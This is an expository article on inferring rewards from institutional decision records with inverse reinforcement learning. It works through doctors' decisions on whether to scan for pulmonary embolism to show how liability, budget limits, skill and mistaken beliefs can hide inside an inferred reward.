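# What values are hidden in rewards inferred from institutional decision records

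## How a reward is inferred from a record of decisions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a machine-learning method that starts with recorded behaviour and searches for a goal, written as a numerical score, that would account for it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the score and searches for the behaviour that earns the most of it. Engineers adopted IRL mainly for tasks that people do well but struggle to describe. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a model helicopter that learned advanced manoeuvres from recordings of an expert operator, whose preferences the program expressed through 24 features of the flight. The same method works on the files of a hospital, lender, police force or online platform, where it estimates what the staff pursue when they decide a case. That estimate may mix the good of the people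 they serve with fear of lawsuits, pressure of work and budget limits.

### A doctor decides whether to scan

A man comes into an emergency department short of breath. The doctor suspects a flare-up of his lung disease, but the cause could be a pulmonary embolism, a clot that has travelled through the bloodstream and blocked an artery of the lung. The standard test for an embolism is a chest CT scan. Many other conditions also cause breathlessness and chest pain, and doctors confirm only about one embolism for every 10 to 20 they suspect, according to the review *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism*.

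Both mistakes can do harm. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that 2.5% of patients with a small embolism die within three months if untreated, and larger clots are more dangerous. A scan costs about $320 under Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, and carries a very small risk of a severe reaction to the contrast dye. The more serious medical risk is a false positive, which puts a healthy person on blood thinners that can cause bleeding.

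Abaluck and colleagues studied doctors' decisions to scan for an embolism in 1.9 million emergency visits by Medicare patients between 2000 and 2009. Doctors ordered the scan at 3.8% of the visits, and 6.9% of the scanned patients turned out to have an embolism. An analyst might have records of several thousand cases from one such doctor. Nobody asked her how many needless scans she would accept to avoid one missed clot, and she may never have put a figure on it. But if she made her choices deliberately, they imply a figure, which the analyst can try to estimate.

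### What the record holds and what it leaves out

A *decision record* is a log of cases, with what the decision maker knew about each, what they decided, and sometimes what followed. The *state* is the situation at the moment of decision. When a doctor decides whether to scan a patient, the state includes the patient's age, symptoms, history, and test results. The *action* is what the doctor does, either scanning or not scanning. Her *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward function* assigns a number to every pair of state and action, representing how much the decision maker values taking that action in that state.

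Modeling a sequence of decisions also requires a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a discount factor, which sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. With these the model is a Markov decision process, the usual framework for IRL. They matter in a week of intensive care, where one day's dose affects the patient's condition the next day, but not much for a single scan.

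The record does not contain the rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes the typical data as a fixed log of states, actions and next states. It notes that health economists can use IRL to quantify the trade-offs between risk and benefit that physicians make implicitly. Recorded outcomes cannot replace the missing rewards, because a hospital file may show that a patient had an embolism but not how bad the doctor thought it would be to miss one. Arora and Doshi accordingly define the IRL problem as finding the reward that best explains the observed behaviour, given a set of observed cases and the decision process without its reward.

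### Guess, compute, compare, adjust

Most IRL methods follow the same loop, which Arora and Doshi set out as a template. The analyst first chooses a form for the reward, often a weighted sum of features, with one weight for each missed clot and another for each needless scan. A program starts with a guess at the weights. It then computes how someone with that reward would behave, compares the result with the record, and changes the weights to reduce the difference, repeating these steps until the match is close enough.

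Computing the behaviour takes a *behavioural model*, an assumed link from reward to choice. The simplest assumption, that people always take the best action, breaks down at once on real data, because a doctor will scan one patient and send home another whose entries in the file are identical. Many IRL methods therefore assume that better actions are more likely without being certain. The usual formula is the softmax rule:

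P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b) / σ), with the sum running over every available action b.

Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what is likely to follow. When σ is near zero, the decision maker almost always takes the action with the highest value, and her choices become almost random as σ grows very large.

Suppose the program sets the penalty for a needless scan at 1, guesses a penalty of 19 for a missed embolism, and holds σ at 0.25. For a patient with a 3% chance of embolism, the expected penalty is 0.03 × 19 = 0.57 for sending him home and 0.97 × 1 = 0.97 for scanning him. The softmax rule then predicts that the doctor scans about 17% of such patients. If her record shows that she scans 88% of them, the guess was too low, so the program raises the penalty for a miss and tries again. At 49, the expected penalty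 for sending the patient home is 1.47, the predicted rate rises to 88%, and the search stops. A real program does this for many kinds of patient and many weights at once, and even then many different rewards may fit the same record.

The best-known version of the loop is maximum-entropy IRL. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced it to model how taxi drivers choose their routes. The method adds up the features of the recorded trips and requires the model's trips to have the same totals on average. Many patterns of behaviour meet that requirement. The method uses the most random one, which has the highest entropy, to avoid inferring preferences beyond what the totals require. In the resulting model, routes with equal reward are equally likely, and a route's likelihood rises exponentially with its reward. In each round, the program works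 backwards from the destination to get the probability of every turn, then forwards to count the features those turns would produce. It then adjusts the weights according to the gap between the recorded and predicted counts.

The data came from 25 Pittsburgh cab drivers over twelve weeks and covered more than 100,000 miles. On trips not used to fit the model, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model in which drivers take the fastest route. The method has since been applied at a much larger scale, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports a Google Maps application with 110 million trips and 360 million parameters.

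Ziebart and colleagues used the cab data to infer a penalty for each type of turn and each mile of road, expressed in seconds of driving. They assumed that drivers were trading off time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance, but the features they fitted described only roads and turns. The penalty for a hard left turn may therefore combine danger, stress and fuel use without showing how much each contributes. Penalties inferred from a hospital's records have the same problem.

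### Why economists reached the same formula

Economists were inferring rewards from choices before machine learning researchers took up the problem. Their method, *dynamic discrete choice*, dates from the 1980s, when John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's models of single choices to choices that unfold over time. In these models people always pick the action that is best for them, and their choices look random only to the observer. The doctor sees things that never reach the file, such as a grey face or a patient who cannot finish a sentence, and each adds a private amount to the value of scanning or of waiting. If these private amounts follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve used to model extreme values) and are independent across actions and decisions, the softmax formula gives the exact probability that a given action has the highest value.

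Maximum-entropy IRL instead treats the randomness as part of the policy, as though the decision maker earned a small bonus for varying her choices. Kang proves that, once the two models are on the same scale, the same reward produces the same values, policy and distribution of recorded cases under both, so no amount of this kind of data can show which model is true.

The disagreement is harmless for predicting routes, but it matters more in a hospital. If a doctor scans only one of two patients who look alike on paper, the accounts differ about why. In the economist's account, she noticed a difference between them. Maximum-entropy IRL treats the variation as part of her policy. An older Bayesian form of IRL, as Rawat and Rust point out, treats it as a failure to optimise, which raises the possibility that errors are mistaken for values.

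The two fields also want the reward for different purposes: machine learning researchers mostly want to train a program to act as the expert did, while economists want to predict what people will do when the rules change. Rawat and Rust give the example of a study of car buyers in Denmark, which has one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The researchers estimated the buyers' preferences and then computed how they would respond to tax rates that Denmark had never tried. This works only if the preferences stay the same when the tax changes. That is a demanding condition for an institution, whose record comes from one *regime*, a setting with fixed rules on liability, pay, budget and policy. If part of what the doctor appears to value is staying out of court, a new malpractice law could change the reward itself.

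### The case of a single decision

When there is one decision with two options, the inference reduces to a line of algebra. The method for this case is inverse decision theory, which earlier researchers proposed for doctors' treatment choices. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) analyses the method statistically and uses an emergency doctor as its running example.

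Let p be the probability that the patient has an embolism, given everything the doctor knows. Let M be the cost of a miss: how much worse it is to send an ill patient home than to scan him. Let F be the cost of a needless action: how much worse it is to scan a healthy patient than to leave him alone. Not scanning carries an expected cost of pM, and scanning carries one of (1 − p)F. The doctor does better to scan when pM is at least (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

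p ≥ F / (F + M).

The right-hand side is her *decision threshold*, the probability above which she acts. Laidlaw and Russell show that only this number affects which rule is best, even though each of the four combinations of decision and truth has its own cost. It is also the only number we can infer from a record of such decisions. For instance, doubling both M and F would not change her decisions.

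Rearranging the formula gives the *implied cost ratio*, M/F = (1 − threshold) / threshold. A doctor who starts scanning at a 2% chance of embolism has a ratio of 0.98 / 0.02 = 49. Of fifty patients who each have a 2% chance, on average one has an embolism and 49 do not. If she is indifferent between scanning all fifty and scanning none, she is treating one missed embolism as 49 times as bad as one needless scan. The ratio is very sensitive to small changes at low thresholds, so a threshold of 1% implies a ratio of 99, while one of 5% implies 19.

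Two per cent is a realistic figure in emergency medicine. Kline, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching*, computed a threshold of 2.0% for patients with a suspected acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or related emergency). They used Pauker and Kassirer's formula, which weighs the risks of a false positive test against the risk of untreated disease. The trial protocol *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* uses the same method and gives 1.8% for embolism. If the probability of embolism is below that, doctors should not order the preliminary blood test, because a positive result would commit them to a scan likely to do more harm than good.

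Researchers worked out those recommended thresholds from medical risks, whereas the doctor's 2% describes her conduct. The comparison still shows that a ratio near 49 need not be a symptom of defensive medicine. It does not show that her reasons are medical, because quite different worries could lead her to the same threshold.

A doctor's threshold has to be inferred from marginal patients, those whom the doctor was nearly indifferent about scanning. In the Medicare data, 6.9% of scans found an embolism, but converting that figure into a ratio of about 13 would be wrong because it averages over everyone scanned, including high-risk patients whom any doctor would have scanned. Abaluck and colleagues built their model to estimate each doctor's threshold separately, and they found that thresholds varied enormously among doctors.

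### Why doubtful cases reveal more

Laidlaw and Russell prove that uncertainty makes preferences easier to infer from this kind of decision. Their example is a traveller who may carry a dangerous disease. If a perfectly accurate test has come back negative, nobody would quarantine him, whatever they think about liberty and public health, so the decision reveals nothing about their views. If he has some symptoms and no test result, the decision will depend on how people weigh his liberty against public health.

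A doctor's threshold for ordering a scan can be inferred by sorting her patients by their probability of embolism and finding the point where her decisions change from "no scan" to "scan". Patients far from that point provide almost no information about where it lies. If every patient had a probability of either 0 or 100%, any threshold in between would fit her record perfectly. Laidlaw and Russell show that no method could then recover the right one, however long the record.

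They also calculate how many decisions are enough when doubtful cases do exist. To place the threshold within a margin ε, with a chance of failure no greater than δ, it suffices to have

ln(2/δ) / (d × ε) decisions,

where d measures how densely patients cluster around the threshold. Suppose one patient in 40 falls within half a percentage point above the line, and one in 40 within half a point below it. Then 148 decisions locate the line to within half a point with 95% confidence. If only one patient in 400 falls in each band, the number rises to 1,476. Half a point sounds precise, but around a threshold of 2% it leaves the cost ratio anywhere between 39 and 66.

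These results assume that the analyst knows each patient's true probability of disease, which Laidlaw and Russell concede is rare in practice. In the basic case, they also assume that the doctor judges that probability correctly and minimises her expected loss. They extend the proof to some decision makers who ignore part of the evidence, but only under further conditions on the errors those decision makers make.

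### What the number may contain

Economists call what a person's choices imply about their wants a *revealed preference*. By extension, a *revealed institutional preference is* the ranking of outcomes that an institution's recorded choices imply if an analyst reads them as deliberate. The ratio of 49 is a small example of such a ranking. A reader could easily take it for a medical judgement about how bad an embolism is, and so for a statement of the *purpose of the service*, which is what the institution exists to achieve for the people it serves. In an emergency department, that purpose is the patient's health.

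But M and F reflect the consequences that influenced the doctor, and some of those may have fallen on her or the hospital. The term *institutional pressure* covers four such influences, when they affect a decision independently of the service's purpose. Liability raises M, because a missed embolism can lead to a lawsuit. Self-protective practice raises M further, because even when a lawsuit is unlikely, a doctor may prefer the choice that is easier to defend to a supervisor or a grieving family. Workload can raise F, because a scan keeps a patient in a bed that somebody else needs, or lower it, because ordering a scan may take less of the doctor's time than a long examination.

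The fourth pressure, budget and pay, looks weak in the Medicare data for the doctor making the decision. The radiologist and the hospital receive the fee for a scan, and Abaluck and colleagues note that the emergency doctor who orders it gets no direct payment. She has at most a diffuse interest in the hospital's finances and in reducing her own malpractice risk. Money could still affect her decisions in other ways. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating a doctor's threshold separately for insured and uninsured patients, since a gap would mean that she weighs the same mistakes differently for different patients.

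Suppose the doctor thinks a missed embolism is 20 times worse for the patient than a needless scan, and fear of a lawsuit and of blame adds another 29. The total is 49, so her threshold for ordering a scan is 2%. A colleague who fears neither, but thinks a missed embolism is 49 times worse for the patient, has the same threshold and orders the same scans when given the same patients. A record of their scans therefore can't show how much of the 49 is concern for the patient and how much is fear of a lawsuit or blame.

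## What choices alone cannot reveal about a reward

The doctor's ratio of 49 might reflect only concern for her patients, or partly fear of a lawsuit. Her choices alone cannot show which, because many different reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well. This problem is called *partial identifiability*, and a longer record does not remove it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that an analyst cannot work out the reward even when they know exactly how often the decision maker takes each action in each situation, and how likely each result is.

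### Two explanations of one ward

Suppose a doctor in intensive care decides every morning whether a recovering patient stays another day or moves to an ordinary ward. Patients who move never come back, the discount factor is 0.9 a day, and the doctor follows the softmax rule with σ = 1. Two analysts explain her record with different rewards. One uses a *bed-day cost*: each further day in intensive care has a reward of −1, and moving the patient has a reward of 0. The other uses a *transfer bonus*: a further day has a reward of 0, and moving the patient has a reward of 10. The first suggests a doctor who wants to spare patients the noise, the tubes and the risk of infection, while the second suggests a hospital that wants to empty its beds quickly. Both rewards predict that she moves 65% of such patients each morning.

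They agree because switching from the bed-day cost to the transfer bonus adds the same total to every course she could take, so it cannot change which one she chooses. If she moves the patient today, the switch adds 10. If she keeps him for ever, it adds 1 a day, which also comes to 10 at this discount factor. If she moves him on any later day, the total added is again 10.

The general form is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + c(s) − γE[c(s′) | s, a].

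Here c assigns each situation a number chosen by the analyst, γ is the discount factor, and the last term averages c over the situations s′ that may come next. In the example, c is 10 in intensive care and 0 on the ward. The new reward r′ adds c for the current situation and subtracts the discounted average of c for the next one. Over a long run of decisions, these terms cancel except for the first c, which is fixed before the doctor chooses anything. In the softmax rule, Q(s, a) rises by c(s) for every action open to her, so the numerator and denominator are multiplied by the same factor and the probabilities do not change.

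Machine-learning researchers call this change *potential shaping*. Once the analyst has fixed σ, the discount factor and the probabilities of what follows each action, any two rewards that produce the same softmax choices differ only by a term of this form, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) explain in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar had this result in 2002. According to Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, Cao and colleagues later rediscovered it for IRL.

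With 100 kinds of patient and two actions, scanning or sending home, there are 200 rewards to infer. The record supplies only one independent frequency for each kind of patient, because the share scanned determines the share sent home. These 100 frequencies are not enough to determine 200 rewards, so one number for each kind of patient remains free.

A good fit therefore proves little, because an analyst can always take the logarithm of the observed frequencies and call the result a reward. For the doctor who scans 88% of patients at 3% risk, that gives −0.13 for scanning and −2.12 for sending the patient home. Rawat and Rust call this estimator trivial, since it reproduces the record perfectly and adds nothing to it. But van der Laan and colleagues prove that it correctly measures how much better one policy is than another by the decision maker's own standards, as long as the discount factor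 and the consequences of each action stay the same.

### Fixing the reward of one action

The usual solution in economics is to choose one "anchor" action in every situation and fix its reward in advance, normally at zero. Magnac and Thesmar proved that this is enough to recover all the other rewards, and Kang gives the proof in three steps. First, with σ = 1, the difference between an action's log frequency and the anchor's equals the difference between their Q values, so the observed frequencies show how much more valuable each action is than the anchor. Second, the anchor's immediate reward is zero, so its whole value comes from what follows it. This gives an equation for the value of each situation, which has exactly one solution. Third, subtracting the discounted future value from each Q value leaves the reward.

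Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation, which sets a zero point without ruling out any preferences. Rawat and Rust describe the same assumption as "far from innocuous". They are right about different questions. In the intensive care example, an analyst who fixes "move" at zero gets the bed-day cost, and one who fixes "stay" at zero gets the transfer bonus. Either reward is adequate for describing the unit as it runs today. But the choice between them matters if the hospital cuts staff on the ordinary ward and 30% of the patients who move are back in intensive care the next morning.

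| | Bed-day cost | Transfer bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for another day in intensive care | −1 | 0 |
| Reward for moving the patient | 0 | +10 |
| Predicted share moved each morning, before the cut | 65% | 65% |
| Predicted share moved each morning, after the cut | 65% | 76% |

The predictions differ because, under the transfer bonus, the doctor can collect the bonus again when a patient comes back. After the cut, the transfer bonus has the same effect on her choices as the bed-day cost plus an extra 2.7 for every transfer. A manager who used the transfer bonus to predict doctors' choices would expect them to send patients out faster as the ward got worse.

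Some anchors can be set from evidence. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and a new engine has a price. Hospitals rarely have a comparable figure. Sending a patient home exposes the doctor to the risk of a missed embolism, and that exposure differs from patient to patient. If an analyst treats sending patients home as a natural zero for everyone, the fear of a lawsuit shifts into the reward for scanning, where it looks like a benefit of the scan. Van der Laan and colleagues allow a looser anchor that fixes the average reward over several actions. They note that outside data on rewards could supply the figure, though someone would still have to measure what the doctor gains or loses in those cases.

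Some policy questions can be answered without an anchor. If a hospital stops offering one treatment and the others work as before, all the equivalent rewards predict the same new behaviour. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, make the general point that some predictions about a changed world can be determined even when the model behind them cannot. But the equivalent rewards can predict different behaviour when a reform changes what an action leads to, as the staffing cut did.

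### Watching the same people under different conditions

The staffing cut exposes the problem, but the doctor's choices after it could also show which reward is wrong. The transfer bonus is wrong if she still moves 65% of patients, and the bed-day cost is wrong if she moves 76%. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that choices in two environments determine the reward up to a constant, provided the environments differ enough in what follows each action or in the discount factor. The constant doesn't matter, because adding the same number to every reward changes no choice. In a single environment, the value of an action mixes what the doctor gets from it now with what she expects from the situation it leads to. A second environment changes what she expects but not the immediate reward, so the analyst can separate the two.

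"Differ enough" can be a hard condition to meet. If only 3% of the patients who moved came back, the bed-day cost would predict a rate of 65% and the transfer bonus 66%, and telling which was right would take tens of thousands of decisions. Cao and colleagues warn that when two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated frequencies can produce large errors in the reward.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments and gives an exact identifiability condition for two decision makers who share an environment and a reward but discount the future differently. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers an analyst who can place the decision maker in any environment. The number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with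 the number of states, so even a large problem needs few. An analyst can't redesign a hospital, however, and in practice has to wait for a reform or compare one hospital with another.

All these results require the reward to be the same in every environment. The analyst can partly check this, because if no single reward fits both records, something besides the environment has changed. But institutions seldom change one thing at a time. For example, a staffing cut may come with a new target for bed occupancy.

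Whether a change in malpractice law changes the doctor's reward depends on how the analyst sets up the model. If the analyst treats being sued as a situation that may follow a missed clot, a law that bars lawsuits changes only what follows the doctor's action, and her dislike of being sued stays the same. If the analyst includes lawsuits in the cost of a miss, the law changes the reward itself. The implied cost ratio uses the second setup.

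### A lawsuit inside a clinical judgement

Even if an analyst recovered the reward without ambiguity, the ratio of 49 could still combine harm to the patient with fear of a lawsuit. The doctor might harm any patient in the record, and any of them might sue, so no comparison within the record separates the two.

Now suppose the same doctors are immune from suit for a year and start scanning at 4% instead of 2%. The implied ratio is now 0.96 / 0.04 = 24, so liability accounted for the other 25. Real comparisons of this kind are possible because active-duty patients in US military hospitals have historically had no right to sue.

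The subtraction takes a good deal for granted:

- The doctors see similar patients in both years and judge their risks in the same way. If they began to overestimate risk during the second year, the analyst would mistake the error for a change in what they value.
- The immunity is complete, and the doctors believe in it.
- Pay, staffing and the supply of scanners stay the same.
- Immunity does not change the cost of a needless scan. It might, because a patient could also sue over bleeding from blood thinners that he never needed. If fear of such suits made up a fifth of that cost, immunity would lower it from 1 to 0.8. A ratio of 24 would then put the cost of a miss at 19.2, and liability's share of the original 49 would be nearly 30.
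- The thresholds are accurate. With an error of half a percentage point either way, the first ratio could lie anywhere from 39 to 66 and the second from 21 to 28, so liability's share could be as little as 11 or as much as 44.

The 24 that remains is not a purely medical figure either. Suppose, as before, that a doctor puts the harm to the patient at 20 and her fear of a lawsuit and of blame at 29. She would behave this way if the lawsuit accounted for 25 of the 29 and blame for 4. The 24 may also include worry about a disciplinary hearing, or a habit she formed in the years when patients could sue her. The queue for the scanner may have made her weigh a needless scan more heavily, which would lower the ratio and make the figure for harm to the patient too low. Removing liability shows the analyst only the effect of liability, so each of the other pressures needs a separate comparison.

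### A shortage of scan slots

An analyst can also mistake a budget limit for a value. Suppose twenty patients arrive in a day, with embolism risks of 1%, 2% and so on up to 20%. The hospital has ten scan slots, and the doctors give them to the ten patients at greatest risk, those at 11% and above. An analyst who sees only the patients' files puts the threshold between 10% and 11% and infers a ratio between 8 and 9. The next year the hospital pays for fifteen slots, so the doctors scan everyone at 6% and above, and the inferred ratio rises to between about 16 and 19. The analyst would conclude that the doctors now care twice as much about missed clots, although their values haven't changed.

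Suppose the doctors' own ratio was 49 throughout. Scanning a patient with risk p then does 49p − (1 − p) = 50p − 1 units of expected good, where one unit is the harm of a needless scan. With ten slots, the first patient to miss out has a 10% risk, and scanning him would be worth 4 units. Economists call this the *shadow price* of the limit, meaning the value of one more slot to the people rationing them. With fifteen slots, the first patient to miss out has a 5% risk, and the shadow price falls to 1.5. Doctors who are short of slots behave as if every scan did this much extra harm. An analyst who does not know about the shortage can only account for their behavior by including that extra harm in the reward.

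The mistake matters when a manager is deciding whether to buy another scanner, because the learned reward can give wrong predictions when the number of slots increases. An analyst who learned a ratio of 8.5 in the first year would predict that doctors with fifteen slots leave five empty, when in fact they fill all fifteen. A program trained to pursue that reward would keep rationing scans after the shortage ended. If the slots were instead cut to five and the analyst knew it, the prediction would still be right, because the learned reward ranks patients by risk and would pick the same five patients as the doctors.

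An analyst who knows about the limit can draw a weaker but safer conclusion. If every slot is full on a day when doctors scan a patient at 11%, that scan shows that their ratio is at least 8. The patient at 10% who was not scanned shows nothing about the ratio, because the doctors may have wanted to scan him. Only days with spare slots reveal the real threshold, so the analyst needs a log of slots as well as patients.

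Researchers call it *choice set misspecification* when an analyst wrongly believes that the decision maker had a particular option. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman and colleagues which found that this mistake can be catastrophic for the inferred reward.

### How wrong the behavioural model may be

So far the doctors have followed the rule that the analyst assumed, apart from the shortage of slots. Real people do not follow any simple rule exactly. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward misleads. The weaker of their two standards requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank every policy in the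 same order.

How much error the inference tolerates depends on the model. If the analyst assumes that people always take the best action, it tolerates none under either standard. Boltzmann rationality, a softmax rule that calculates each action's value as if all later choices will be ideal, tolerates the most. It meets the weaker standard whenever the best action in each situation is also the most common one and every action has some chance of being taken, and the frequencies can otherwise be almost anything. It meets the stricter standard only if the analyst gets nothing wrong except σ. The maximum-entropy model also meets the stricter standard when σ is the only error, but Skalse and Abate found no simple description of the errors it tolerates under the weaker one.

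The result for Boltzmann rationality implies that the effect of institutional pressure depends on whether it changes the most common choice. Suppose the 24 in the liability example is entirely harm to patients, and an analyst wants the inferred reward to reflect that harm alone. Scanning is the better choice for a patient with a 6% risk, so if fear of a lawsuit raises the scan rate from 70% to 90%, the analyst still learns that scanning is better. A patient with a 3% risk would be better off without the scan, but a doctor who fears a lawsuit usually orders it. The most common action is then no longer the best one for the patient, and the guarantee no longer holds. A large change in the scan rate may therefore matter less than a small one that crosses 50%.

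None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what follows each action, even under the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate extend this to nearly any natural behavioural model. They call the discounting result surprising because analysts tend to choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

In the intensive care example, an analyst who fixes "stay" at zero and assumes a discount factor of 0.5 infers a transfer bonus of about 1.7, when the correct figure is 10. The model matches the record perfectly as long as the analyst keeps using 0.5, which hides the error. With the true discount factor of 0.9, the inferred reward predicts that the doctor moves 26% of her patients each morning, but she actually moves 65%.

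These theorems require the best policies, or the whole ranking, to match exactly. Skalse and Abate expect that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct answer, but they left that case to later work. They have since cited experiments by Chan and colleagues, which found that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves.

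There may also be no correct discount factor to infer. A constant discount factor implies that people who prefer a larger, later reward today will still prefer it when the time comes, but people often change their minds. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. The rewards are −1 for joining, −16 for exercising one step later, and 30 for the benefits one step after that. He discounts hyperbolically, multiplying rewards one step away by 1/2 and rewards two steps away by 1/3. Before joining, he values the plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so he joins. Once he is a member, he values exercising at −16 + 15 = −1, so he never goes.

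"Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting" proves that inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot recover enough about the reward of a decision maker who discounts the future non-exponentially to identify the best policy. Its framework also includes decision makers who count all reward up to a fixed horizon and none after it. A hospital that regulators judge on deaths within thirty days has a reason to plan in roughly that way.

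## Telling preferences apart from skill and mistaken beliefs

Suppose an emergency doctor considers missing an embolism 49 times as bad as doing an unnecessary scan, so she should scan only patients whose risk is at least 2%. She might still scan a man whose true risk is 1%. She may not be very good at telling higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones and mistake him for a sicker patient, or she may rank her patients perfectly but believe that everyone's risk is twice what it is. An analyst who assumes that she judges risk correctly would wrongly conclude that she considers a missed embolism at least 99 times as bad as an unnecessary scan.

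*Skill* is how accurately a decision maker tells cases apart. A mistaken belief is a consistent error about probabilities, and even a highly skilled doctor can hold one. An analyst who ignores either will mistake it for a value. A hospital that wants fewer needless scans needs to know the difference, because training helps a doctor who can't tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones, but not one who considers a missed clot 99 times worse than a needless scan. An error mistaken for a value would also become part of the goal of any program trained on the inferred reward, and the program would keep ordering scans at a 1% chance of a clot. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) warn of this gap in algorithms that automate a radiologist's work, which predict the diagnosis she makes in the moment when their designers hope for her considered judgement.

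### Why behaviour alone cannot separate them

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person using a reward and a "planner" that turns the reward into a policy. The planner is a behavioural model that includes all of the person's biases and limitations. Their analyst has to infer both the reward and the planner, whereas Skalse and Abate's analyst starts from an assumed behavioural model.

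Without further assumptions, an analyst who doesn't know how a doctor plans cannot infer the doctor's reward from behaviour. Any proposed reward fits the observed behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever reward it receives. Observing the doctor at a second hospital or under different staffing can narrow down the reward if the analyst knows how the doctor plans. It doesn't help otherwise, because an unknown planner may respond to each new setting in any way. A program that acts on the doctor's behalf could therefore incur a loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

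Scientists usually deal with such freedom by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and find that the preference leads to absurd answers. For a doctor who scans at 2%, three of the simplest explanations are:

- She wants nothing, and scans at 2% whatever the consequences.
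- She earns a point for doing exactly what she does and nothing for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She loses a point for doing exactly what she does, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these needs only a description of her behaviour and a few more lines of code. No pair can be much shorter, because every pair has to reproduce her behaviour. A realistic account is longer because it also has to specify, for instance, how far she overestimates rare dangers and in which patients. This last claim has an argument behind it but no proof. The results also assume a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code.

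After an analyst rules out the three absurd explanations, a worse one remains. It reverses the sign of the realistic reward and makes the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, which gives the same behaviour at almost the same complexity. Under this explanation, a doctor wants her patients to die of clots but consistently acts against that goal.

Choosing between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a claim about the reward or the planner that cannot be learned from observing behaviour. People constantly make such assumptions about one another. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he is probably bluffing. Or she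 may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the winning pair. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. Someone who knew Alice could tell which she wanted by watching her on other evenings, but would have to rely on many assumptions about what people want and how they reason.

Few people would object to the assumption that a hospital's doctors are trying to find disease, and it rules out the malevolent doctor. Separating skill from values requires stronger assumptions, which are easier to dispute. It also requires evidence about what happened to the patients afterwards, which Armstrong and Mindermann's analyst did not have.

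### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, had that evidence for 5.5 million chest X-rays taken between October 1999 and September 2015. The X-rays came from emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration, which runs the US government's hospitals for former military personnel. After exclusions, they analysed about 4.7 million cases read by 3,199 radiologists. They counted a case as a miss if the patient went home without a pneumonia diagnosis but received one within the next ten days.

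The study relies on X-rays normally going to whichever radiologist is on call. Two radiologists who work in the same place at similar times should therefore see similar patients, so differences in their results should come from the radiologists themselves. Chan and colleagues checked whether the patients were similar using 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders. They found small imbalances across all 104 local units and negligible ones in a subset of 44.

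For each extra percentage point in a radiologist's diagnosis rate, the miss rate rose by about 0.3 points, and by slightly more in the 44 well-balanced units. Differences in values alone cannot produce that pattern. If all radiologists were equally skilled, they would rank patients in the same order and differ only in their threshold for diagnosis. One who diagnosed more patients would catch everyone her colleague caught and perhaps some others, so her miss rate could not be higher. Radiologists who diagnosed more must therefore, on the whole, have been worse at telling who was ill.

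The finding also casts some doubt on the variation in scanning thresholds that Abaluck and colleagues reported. Chan and colleagues point out that that study assumed all doctors rank patients equally well, so some of the variation may reflect differences in skill.

To measure skill and preferences separately, Chan and colleagues built a model in which each patient's illness is a value drawn from a bell curve, with pneumonia above a fixed cutoff. The radiologist observes this value with some error. Her skill is the correlation between what she observes and the true value, which averaged 0.85 and ran from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93 at the 90th. The model assumes that she knows her own skill and chooses the diagnosis threshold that minimises her expected loss. On average, radiologists treated a miss as 6.71 times as bad as a needless diagnosis, ranging from 5.60 at the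 10th percentile to 7.91 at the 90th.

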